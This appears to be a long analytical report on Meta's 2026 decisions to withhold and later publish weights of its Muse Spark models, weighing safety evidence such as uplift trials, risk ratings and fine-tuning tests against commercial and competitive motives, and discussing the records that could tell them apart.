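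Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with no benefit and with a fairly large one.

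This result casts doubt on Meta's high rating, since Meta reported no comparable trial with Muse Spark. It also makes the bottleneck tests less reassuring, because two models with similar scores might give novices quite different amounts of practical help. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it may understate how much Muse Spark could have helped the same people.

Even when developers are right that each release adds little risk, many such releases can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model lets an attacker complete three percentage points more of the work than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after ten releases the total has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned of this in 2025 and said developers should consider absolute danger as well as marginal risk. OpenAI had an interest in keeping other companies'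 open models in check, but that interest does not affect the arithmetic.

The baseline kept rising after Muse Spark's launch. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, examined the model's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at such attacks, had reached step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

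Those figures cover only cyberattacks, and Meta could not have relied in April on a model that came out in July. But they mean that the marginal risk of publishing the same weights can fall within months. A developer that cared only about safety might therefore withhold a model's weights at first and publish them later without changing its principles.

### What a cautious developer could have decided

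A safety-minded developer could reasonably have withheld Muse Spark's weights in April 2026. Testers had found that the unprotected model might help someone build a weapon, and there was good reason to expect the remaining protections to fail in a downloaded copy. The comparison with open models suggested that releasing the weights would add little danger, but it covered 44 tasks and left out some of the worst possibilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also acknowledges that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards.

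The case for delaying publication is much stronger than the case for permanently refusing to publish. Withholding weights also has drawbacks for safety, since outside researchers can't examine the model as closely and defenders can't run it on their own machines. A cautious developer would have used the delay to test whether the weights were too dangerous to publish, by retraining a copy and comparing it with open models retrained in the same way. If the difference had been small, publishing would also have been defensible.

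Developers also have options between offering a model only through an app and publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

This evidence doesn't establish that Meta withheld the weights for safety reasons. A company protecting its revenue would have had the same test results and could have cited the same risks. Meta used the open models' scores to check that its tests could tell strong models from weak ones, and drew no conclusion from those scores about publishing Muse Spark's weights.

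Meta could also have afforded to find out more. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars, while Meta was spending tens of billions a year on data centers and equipment. Meta may have lacked the time to run the tests before April, or it may have seen no need for them because it had already decided to withhold the weights.

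## What the return to open weights shows

Six months after withholding Muse Spark's weights in April, Meta published the weights of a later version. If Meta withheld the April weights over safety concerns, something should since have made publication safer, such as better safeguards or rivals' open models that already offered the same help with dangerous tasks. If it withheld them for commercial reasons, it should since have gained a business reason to give a model away. There is some evidence of both changes, so choosing between the explanations depends mainly on which one fits the details better.

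### What Meta opened and what it kept

*Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer, the 30-billion-parameter model that Meta published on August 10, 2026, as a distilled version of Muse Spark. The same day, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model days earlier. *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that the weights would follow within a few weeks, but Meta took a little over nine weeks to release them.

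| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights as of October 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | Withheld |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | Withheld |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Early August | Published October 15 as Muse Spark Open, after more safety training |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10 | Published at launch |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | Withheld |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 12 | Withheld |

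Glimmer's release is weak evidence of Meta's motive. A model small enough for a home computer is less dangerous than Muse Spark and worth less to paying customers, so either motive, safety or competition, would lead Meta to give it away first. Version 1.2 is a better test because it is a full-sized successor to the model Meta withheld.

When Meta promised in August to release the weights of version 1.2, it was probably the most capable model the company offered. So Meta was willing, at least briefly, to commit to opening its best public model. By the time it released the weights, it had launched version 1.3 and Muse Wonder, and version 1.2 was no longer its best model.

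### How Muse Spark Open relates to the model withheld in April

Muse Spark Open, which Meta built from version 1.2, has the same base model as version 1.3, according to PyTorch. A base model has finished its main training, but developers have not yet taught it to follow instructions, use tools or refuse dangerous requests.

Because Muse Spark Open came out after version 1.3, some observers suspected that it was a newer model that Meta had damaged during safety training. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thought it much more likely that Meta had started from version 1.2. In that case, the extra safety training had lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by only about one point.

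Muse Spark Open is therefore a different model from the April one, whose biological test results Wang said helped inform the decision to withhold it. Muse Spark Open is very probably more capable, since version 1.1 had already improved on the April model across a range of tests. Version 1.1's risks before safeguards had grown too. In April Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk moderate or lower, but in July it could not rule out high risk for version 1.1 in either cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons.

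Meta later published the weights of a stronger successor to Muse Spark, which counts against the simplest safety explanation, that Muse Spark was too capable to publish. Meta could still have acted for safety reasons both times if its safeguards had improved enough by October, or if attackers had gained equally good alternatives.

The shared base model also makes it harder to explain why Meta released the weights of version 1.2 but withheld those of version 1.3. A model learns most of what it knows about biology during its main training, so the two versions probably know about the same amount. If that knowledge was safe to publish in version 1.2, it is unlikely to be the reason Meta withheld version 1.3. Later training could have made version 1.3 better at long tasks such as hacking, which would be a safety reason to withhold it. Meta may also have wanted to keep selling the better version.

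### The safety evidence for Muse Spark Open

In its October announcement, Meta wrote that the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement doesn't name the categories, give a rating or refusal rate for any of them, or mention malicious fine-tuning. Meta put the detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

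Meta released the weights before publishing the full report, although its April framework had listed a move from closed to open release as a reason to update a preparedness report promptly. It is unclear whether the full report has appeared since. If outside experts reading it found a serious gap in the testing, it would be too late to withhold the weights.

Meta added the extra safety training to make up for the absence of the guardrails that run on its servers. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta still recommends that developers add guardrails suited to their own use.

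Someone who deliberately tries to undo the extra training may succeed. In OpenAI's test, retraining removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, and Meta supplied software for retraining Muse Spark Open on the day it released the model.

Meta's claim that the model met its thresholds may cover this danger. Under the April framework, testers had to train a model further in the dangerous subjects before Meta could publish its weights. If Meta kept that rule when it renamed the framework, its testers must have given a copy of Muse Spark Open this training and judged the residual risk moderate or lower. They did not test the original Muse Spark this way.

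Even then, the model might have passed for reasons that had little to do with the extra safety training. If the retrained copy kept refusing dangerous requests, the new safeguards made the release acceptable. But testers might instead have found that the copy was dangerous and concluded that few attackers could afford to retrain a model with 816 billion parameters, or that Chinese models already offered as much help.

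### The nine weeks between promise and release

The safety reading is that Meta spent the time between August and October making version 1.2 safe to publish. On this reading, it took a model that was acceptable as a closed service, gave it more safety training and tested it before releasing the weights. The delay partly supports this, because Meta had set itself a target of a few weeks and had commercial reasons to meet it. According to Lambert, Z.AI released GLM-5.3, a stronger open model than Muse Spark Open, only eight days after Meta's promise.

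Besides safety training, Meta optimized the model for Apple computers, wrote faster code for running it on Nvidia and AMD chips, arranged for several companies to host it and drew up a new license. Any of these could have caused the delay. Waiting also let Meta launch Muse Wonder first, so it already had a better model to sell when it released this one for free.

On the commercial reading, Meta's promise reveals more about its motives than the delay does. Meta committed to publishing version 1.2 before it had published any assessment of it as a downloadable model. If safety tests were going to decide the release, Meta would have been wiser to say it would publish the weights if the model passed. Meta could have run the necessary tests privately before August, but that would make it harder to explain why the model needed more safety training afterward.

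A more modest safety explanation fits better. By August, Meta may have known enough to expect that it could make the model safe enough to release, and set a date before finishing the work, as companies often do with products. If so, safety affected how and when Meta released the model, but only after Meta had decided to return to open weights.

If about two months of extra training made a stronger model fit to publish and lowered its index score by one point, Meta could perhaps have done the same for the original Muse Spark by the summer. It released version 1.1 through an API instead. Improving a newer model was arguably a better use of the staff's time, and Meta had just rebuilt its training methods, so it may not yet have known how to make the safeguards hold. But the April biology results explain why Meta left the original closed for good only if such training was not possible then.

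### Zuckerberg's August essay

Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on the day Meta released Glimmer. He proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and criticized the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He wrote that, historically, people who hoped an absolute power would provide for them had not ended up safe.

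Much of the essay continues his July 2025 memo on personal superintelligence. In both, he wanted individuals to direct powerful AI toward their own goals, but he described the source of danger quite differently. In the memo, he wrote that superintelligence raised new safety concerns and that Meta would reduce the risk by being careful about what it open-sourced. In the essay, he wrote that the danger comes from a few institutions controlling superintelligence and that the remedy is to share it widely.

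The memo's reasoning implies more caution about publishing weights as models become more capable, but the essay's implies that it also becomes more worrying if only a few companies have those models. Someone can consistently hold both views, and Zuckerberg seems to have done so in 2024, when he argued for a balance of power but admitted that it might not protect people from biological weapons. Still, he emphasized caution when Meta was preparing to close its models and a balance of power when it was preparing to reopen them.

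The essay's promise of access for everyone also doesn't require open weights. Zuckerberg said Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and use an auction to set prices for those who wanted more computing power. Meta can do both from its own servers. Downloadable weights spread control much further than this arrangement, in which a billion people could have access to superintelligence while one company decided what it would do for them and when to change it.

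In September, Zuckerberg went further on the podcast Sources, saying it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. Constantin described this as close to the opposite of Meta's policy in October, when it kept Muse Wonder's weights private. The comparison is a little unfair, since Meta sells access to Muse Wonder and Zuckerberg seems to have been talking about models that nobody outside a company can use. But Muse Wonder's customers still depend on Meta, and his argument about the balance of power gives a reason to avoid that kind of dependence.

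News coverage of the essay focused on Meta's competitors. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) called it an apparent jab at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that Zuckerberg presented Meta's open models as critical to challenging Chinese ones. He also urged the American government to support this effort. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed the release to customer demand. It said that the cost of running AI had surged, that businesses wanted control of the models they used, and that Meta had "read the room".

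That plausibly explains why Meta's commercial interests had changed. Four months earlier, Meta had an impressive new model and could hope to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic by selling access to it. By August, many customers wanted models they could run themselves, and Chinese companies were supplying them.

### Competition with Chinese open models

Muse Spark Open helped narrow a large gap between Chinese and Western open-weight models. Lambert estimated in October that, without it and a new model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open somewhat above GLM-5.2 and behind GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

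Meta still had reason to release its model even though it was behind those models. Lambert has found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. A developer who would rather not depend on a Chinese company might accept a slightly weaker model from Meta and later pay for Muse Wonder when a task required it.

Wang made the national rivalry explicit when he said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American, Constantin reported. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang also expected developers in China to use the model and saw that as a good outcome. In 2025, by contrast, some people at Meta were upset that DeepSeek had built on Llama.

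The change makes more sense given how the models compared. Meta withheld the weights of its April model, which had outscored GLM-5.1 and could have helped Chinese rivals catch up. When it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, the strongest of those rivals, including Moonshot and Z.AI, already had better open models, so the weights could not help them very much.

The same pattern fits a concern about marginal risk, which was probably lower in October because attackers could already download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. A cautious developer and one trying to protect a competitive lead would both publish a model once others had overtaken it.

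Meta's own tests somewhat weaken the safety version of this argument, because Muse Spark already roughly matched the strongest open model on weapons-related tasks in April. If parity with open models made the October release acceptable, then by those tests releasing the weights in April would have been nearly acceptable too. General ability changed much more between April and October, and it matters at least as much for business as for hacking.

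### The license

Glimmer's Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use the model commercially. Meta wrote the Muse Model License for Muse Spark Open, with what it called "limited commercial terms". Lambert summarized the main restrictions. Companies that use the model in a product must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. Companies with total revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model. Riley had reported a lower limit of $20 million a year for companies selling hosted access.

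Whichever figure is right, the revenue limit is not a safety measure. It restricts large, established companies, which are easy to identify and have a lot to lose from misusing a model. A small group trying to make a weapon would fall below the limit and ignore the license anyway. Lambert explained that other developers of open models have adopted similar limits to claim a share of the revenue when hosting companies resell access.

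The license thus gives Meta some of the benefits of a closed model. Small developers can use Muse Spark Open freely and get used to Meta's tools, while the companies most able to compete with Meta's API have to negotiate. The license also reduces the commercial cost of publishing weights, which may help explain why Meta was willing to publish this model and not the April one. But the idea was not new in October, and Meta could have written similar terms six months earlier, so the lack of a suitable license can't have prevented an open release in April.

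Lambert also noted that the restrictions cover the model's outputs and models derived from it, which makes it legally uncertain whether developers can train other models on text that Muse Spark Open generates. If Meta could enforce these terms, they would protect it against some of the copying that its staff had worried about. Lambert expected many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

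The European Union's exemption for open-source models is a weak commercial explanation for the October release, although Constantin and Kitson both connected the two. Constantin had explained in September that a license can't qualify if it contains a non-commercial clause or a user threshold. Muse Spark Open's license has a revenue limit, which is very similar to a user threshold, so the model probably doesn't qualify, even if regulators decide that it poses no systemic risk. Glimmer has a much better claim to the exemption.

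### What Meta still withheld

Three days before it published Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder and the more powerful Muse Wonder Full without releasing their weights. It trained them at Prometheus, a data center that draws about a gigawatt of power, and built them on larger base models than those behind the Muse Spark series. Lambert placed them behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional tests and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

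Meta reserved Muse Wonder Full for subscribers to its coding tool and planned to bring Muse Wonder to its assistant later, again starting with subscribers. It was now selling its best models before offering them to the general public, whereas in April it had put Muse Spark straight into a free app. That business barely existed in April, but by October publishing the weights of Meta's best model would have threatened it.

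Wang said Meta would generally not open-source its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities," in remarks that Constantin quotes from Bloomberg. Since Wang mentioned safety separately, "capabilities" more naturally suggests that Meta wanted to keep its best technology for itself than that stronger models are more dangerous.

His policy also depends on how a model ranks among Meta's models rather than on a fixed level of danger. Under a safety threshold, Meta could publish even its strongest model if it passed, but would have to withhold any model that failed. Under Wang's policy, a model becomes a candidate for release when Meta builds a better one, even if the older model is as dangerous as before. Rank is still a rough guide to risk, because a developer knows least about its newest and most capable model. Wang also said "generally", so Meta could still release its best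 model or withhold an older one.

Meta's published risk ratings do not explain which models' weights it chose to release. Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder, before safeguards, posed a high chemical and biological risk, but it had reached the same conclusion about Muse Spark 1.1 and then published the weights of the next version. Muse Wonder and the released version may still differ in how dangerous a retrained copy would be. But Wang cited a general policy as the reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed, not a test of retrained copies.

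## What evidence would tell the explanations apart

The best single piece of evidence for the mixed explanation is an Axios report from April 6, 2026. Its sources said Meta wanted to keep some parts proprietary and rule out new safety risks before publishing open versions. They gave both reasons before Meta had launched a closed model it needed to defend.

### Two conditions for publishing

If the report is right, Meta had to meet both conditions before it published any weights, and in April it had probably met neither. The sources said Meta still had to do the safety check, which fits the lack of a retraining test in the preparedness report. By October Meta had given a later version extra safety training and launched Muse Wonder, which let it publish an older model while keeping its best technology private.

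Wang's October remark about "both safety and capabilities" also combined two reasons. Kitson gave the second as "performance", which sounds less like a worry about competitors. But the Chinese wording in Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026) means "capability", so Wang probably said "capabilities".

The Axios report's anonymous sources didn't say which pieces Meta wanted to keep or why. Axios itself added that Meta would stay closed where its models gave it a "competitive edge". The mixed explanation is easy to believe because almost any sign of either motive fits it, but it explains little until someone specifies how much each motive mattered.

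### What it means for a motive to drive a decision

Whether a motive drove the decision depends on what Meta would have done without it. Would Meta have withheld the weights in April 2026 if its testers had found nothing worrying? Would it have withheld them if it had no revenue or competitive position to protect?

| Without the safety concern | Without the commercial pressure | What drove the decision |
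|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Published | Commercial pressure |
| Published | Withheld | Safety |
| Withheld | Withheld | Either motive was enough alone |
| Published | Published | Meta needed both motives |

The conditions that Axios reported suggest that either motive alone was enough. But Meta's leaders may have valued open source enough to give up some revenue for it. In that case, it might have taken both the biology results and the commercial reasons to make them close the model.

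It isn't always obvious which explanation a motive supports. In September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that AI companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026). Fear of lawsuits is a financial motive, but Meta would have no reason to fear them if the model were harmless. This motive therefore counts as a safety concern, even though a company acting on it may care only about its own money.

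Meta can benefit commercially from user data as well as from charging for API access. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) noted that Meta AI's policies let the company train on nearly every interaction people have with the assistant. Meta collects no such data when people download the weights and run the model themselves, as Patience (2026) pointed out in *Meta Reopens Its Models*. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to keep the model on its own servers even while offering the app for free.

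### Why most of the known evidence fits both explanations

Social scientists use a method called process tracing to work out what caused a single event. Stephen Van Evera named several of its tests in his 1997 *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*. A "hoop test" looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. For example, a burglary suspect who was abroad that night is innocent, but having been in town is only weak evidence of guilt. A "smoking-gun test" looks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true, such as the stolen goods in the suspect's car. Finding them there nearly proves guilt, but the suspect could still be guilty if they aren't found.

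The available evidence doesn't rule out either explanation. The safety explanation can be true only if someone at Meta was worried about the model before the company decided what to do with the weights. The high rating and Wang's account of early training make that likely. The commercial explanation can be true only if Meta expected to gain from a closed model, and people familiar with its plans said in 2025 that it was considering charging for one. Neither the worry nor the expected gain would be surprising if the other explanation were true.

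Public statements about safety are weak evidence too, because a company would make them whether or not it was sincere. Zuckerberg suspects other companies of making them insincerely. In his August essay for Meta, he warned against labs that train powerful models and don't release them, even if the labs call this the responsible and safe choice.

A passage in the same essay counts slightly against the safety explanation. Zuckerberg wrote that bad actors had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but this had rarely become a significant issue. He wanted Meta to adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. He also told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. Someone who had withheld a model four months earlier because of biological risk would be a little less likely to write that passage. But he wrote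 it on the day Meta returned to open weights, when he had reason to play down the danger, and he also said labs should keep working to reduce biological and chemical risks.

Meta's finances don't show which explanation is right either. According to Patience, by August the company had raised the minimum it expected to spend on capital projects in 2026 to $130 billion, and its free cash flow in the second quarter had fallen 91% from a year earlier. If Meta had closed Muse Spark because it needed money, it had even more reason to keep its models closed as its cash flow fell. Instead it promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2. Patience explains that commercially too. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses less than its rivals do by giving a model away, and it pays nothing when customers run the model on their own hardware. Since commercial motives could explain both closing and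 opening a model, neither decision is a good test of that explanation.

The speed of the August change seems to be stronger evidence. Meta launched version 1.2 with closed weights on August 5, without mentioning open source, and on August 10 it promised to publish them. Patience thought that a change of strategy within a working week looked like a response to something. Five days is too short for a thorough new round of safety testing, so a new safety finding probably wasn't the cause. However, Meta may have planned both announcements weeks before, in which case the gap isn't evidence of its reasons.

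Comparing Meta with another company doesn't help much. Axios noted that Alibaba, which had also built its reputation on open models, had recently kept its most powerful new Qwen models proprietary. Alibaba's decision can't have depended on Muse Spark's test results, so the two companies may have been responding to something they had in common. That could be either the rising commercial value of strong models or their growing danger.

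### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule can combine weak pieces of evidence. It starts with the odds of one explanation against another. For each piece of evidence, it multiplies those odds by how many times as likely the evidence is under the first explanation as under the second. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if safety drove the decision | Chance if commerce drove it | Ratio |
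|---|---|---|---|
| Meta rated the unprotected model high risk | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Zuckerberg signaled a retreat more than eight months before Meta published a rating of the model | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

Someone who starts at even odds would calculate 1 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Odds of 0.8 to 1 give the safety explanation a probability of 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 44%. This is close to the initial 50% because the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel out.

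The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. Zuckerberg had been saying since 2024 that a more capable model might make him stop publishing weights, so an early signal may not be very surprising under the safety explanation. Raising its chance under that explanation from 30% to 45% lifts the final probability of the safety explanation to 55%. However, the rating measured what the model could do, and honest testers would have reached it whatever the executives wanted. If the rating was equally likely under both explanations, the probability falls to 33%. The starting odds matter even more. With the original ratios, someone who began at three to one in favor of safety would end at 71%, and someone who began at three to one against would end at 21%.

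The calculation also treats the pieces of evidence as independent, meaning that under a given explanation, learning one doesn't change the chance of another. It is easy to break this assumption by counting the same fact more than once. For example, Wang discussed the biology finding in interviews in May and June. Counting each interview as new evidence with a ratio of 1.6 would raise the probability from 44% to 67%, even though both interviews mostly repeat what the rating already established.

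A third explanation is that both motives were at work. In that case, a high rating might be as likely as under the safety explanation (80%) and an early retreat as likely as under the commercial one (60%). If all three explanations start out equally likely, the mixed one then comes out at 47%, the commercial one at 29% and the safety one at 24%. The mixed explanation comes out highest because it was given the higher probability for each piece of evidence. Someone who thinks this makes it fit the evidence too easily could reasonably give it a lower starting probability.

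### Records that could move the odds much further

The most useful document would be a risk assessment of publishing Muse Spark's weights, dated before Meta decided to withhold them. If testers had retrained a copy and rated the remaining risk high, Meta's framework would have forbidden publication. That would show that safety was a sufficient reason to withhold the weights, even without a commercial one, but not that Meta would otherwise have published them. If the weights had passed and Meta had withheld them anyway, that would be strong evidence against the safety explanation. An assessment written after the decision would be much weaker evidence, because its writers would have known which conclusion suited Meta.

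A weaker model that Meta kept closed, although testers had found no serious danger in it, would suggest that Meta withholds weights even without a safety concern. The model would have to be good enough to sell, because a company may keep a poor model closed to avoid embarrassment, however safe it is. That rules out Behemoth, which performed poorly in Meta's own tests.

A profitable release that Meta blocked because of a safety finding would support the safety explanation. Zuckerberg described something close to this when he said that Meta delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make sure it was safe and secure, ABC News reported. Meta badly wants people to use its agent, so a delay that long would suggest that safety concerns can override its commercial interests. But the evidence is Zuckerberg's own statement, made while he was arguing that AI companies didn't need to coordinate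 a slowdown, and products also run late for ordinary reasons. Dated test results and a launch schedule would make the claim much stronger.

Internal messages and planning documents could answer both questions. A launch plan that included downloadable weights until the biology warning arrived would be nearly conclusive evidence for the safety explanation. A revenue forecast from the autumn of 2025 that already assumed closed weights would support the commercial one. Zuckerberg's messages matter most. He wrote in August that the chief executives of all frontier labs had extensive authority over releases, so what the testers or the finance department believed matters mainly if it influenced him.

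### Who could obtain them

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. If Meta offers a model through an app but keeps the weights, the law requires it to report on that deployment but not to explain why it withheld the weights.

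SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. That could cover what Wang said in May and June 2026, but not Zuckerberg's 2025 memo, which came before the law took effect. California's attorney general could investigate if there were reason to think Wang had invented the link between the biology finding and the closed weights. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a claim that a finding "helped inform" a decision would be very hard to prove false.

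The law's protection for whistleblowers is also narrow. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. An employee who reported that Meta had withheld weights to protect its revenue would usually be reporting neither. That employee might also work in finance or product planning, which the protection doesn't cover.

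Outside auditors will have access to more of Meta's records, but they may not examine its April decision to withhold weights. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. It includes internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Reuters reported on December 3 that Meta and five other companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. A safety auditor could check whether Meta follows its release rules from then on, but may have little reason to revisit a decision that kept weights off the internet.

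The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can demand internal documents and testimony. In September 2025 it ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children, but that inquiry has little to do with weights. To investigate why Meta withheld weights, the agency would need to suspect that the company had deceived customers or developers about its plans for open models. Even then, it keeps much of what it collects confidential unless it brings a case.

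Lawsuits have already exposed Meta's internal discussions about AI. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors, filings made public in January 2025 included messages in which employees discussed training Llama on pirated books. The plaintiffs could get those messages because the source of the training data was central to their claim. A plaintiff seeking messages about the decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights would likewise need a claim that depended on Meta's reasons. Shareholders might bring one by arguing that Zuckerberg misled them on the July 2025 earnings call, but they would need to show that his statement was false and cost them money. On the same call he also mentioned helping competitors, so the case would be difficult to win.

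### The board's new role

In August 2026, Zuckerberg promised Meta's independent directors power over the company's safety criteria. Under the plan, they will also review whether each release meets those criteria. Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence.

The directors are separate from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its social networks. The Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to companies building AI, does not give the Board a say over Meta's models.

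The directors' review could create the kind of dated record that is missing for April. But Zuckerberg described a review of releases, so the directors may never review a decision to keep weights private. If Meta proposes only an API, they can confirm that the API meets the criteria without asking whether the weights would. They could require management to submit an open-weight assessment for every major model, though nothing Zuckerberg announced obliges them to. Zuckerberg also controls Meta, so the directors depend on his votes for their seats.

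Meta does not appear to have published a charter for this arrangement or a board review of any model. It didn't mention the directors when it announced Muse Spark Open. Patience thought the new structure was a meaningful concession, but that the real test would come when Meta considered opening a frontier-class model. Muse Spark Open was a weak test because it trailed both Muse Wonder and the best Chinese open models.

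The board may also hold older records. Meta's April 2026 proxy statement, which informs shareholders about the company's governance, described a committee of directors that oversees core strategic business risks (Meta, 2026). If the committee discussed whether to withhold the weights of the company's best model, its minutes might record the reasons. Meta's next proxy statement could at least show whether the directors have used their new powers.

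### What outsiders can watch for

Some useful evidence is already public. Meta still hasn't released the weights of the original Muse Spark, which slightly favors the safety explanation. The model has lost most of its commercial value now that anyone can download a stronger successor. Meta would therefore lose little by publishing it if competition were the only worry, but it would still have a reason not to if it thought the safeguards were weak. This evidence is only slight because few people would want the old model and preparing it for release would take work.

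Muse Spark 1.3 is a better case to watch. According to Constantin, Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights when it came out in September. If Meta publishes them soon after the model stops being worth selling, without reporting a retraining test, that would suggest the company releases models according to their commercial value. If it still withholds them after that point and publishes test results showing that a retrained copy failed, safety would be a much better explanation than competition.

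Muse Wonder could eventually provide the hardest test. On launch day, Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*), and Wang's general policy three days later allowed exceptions. Meta could test a retrained copy of Muse Wonder and publish the result while the model is still its best. If the weights passed and Meta still withheld them, it would have to give a reason other than catastrophic risk.
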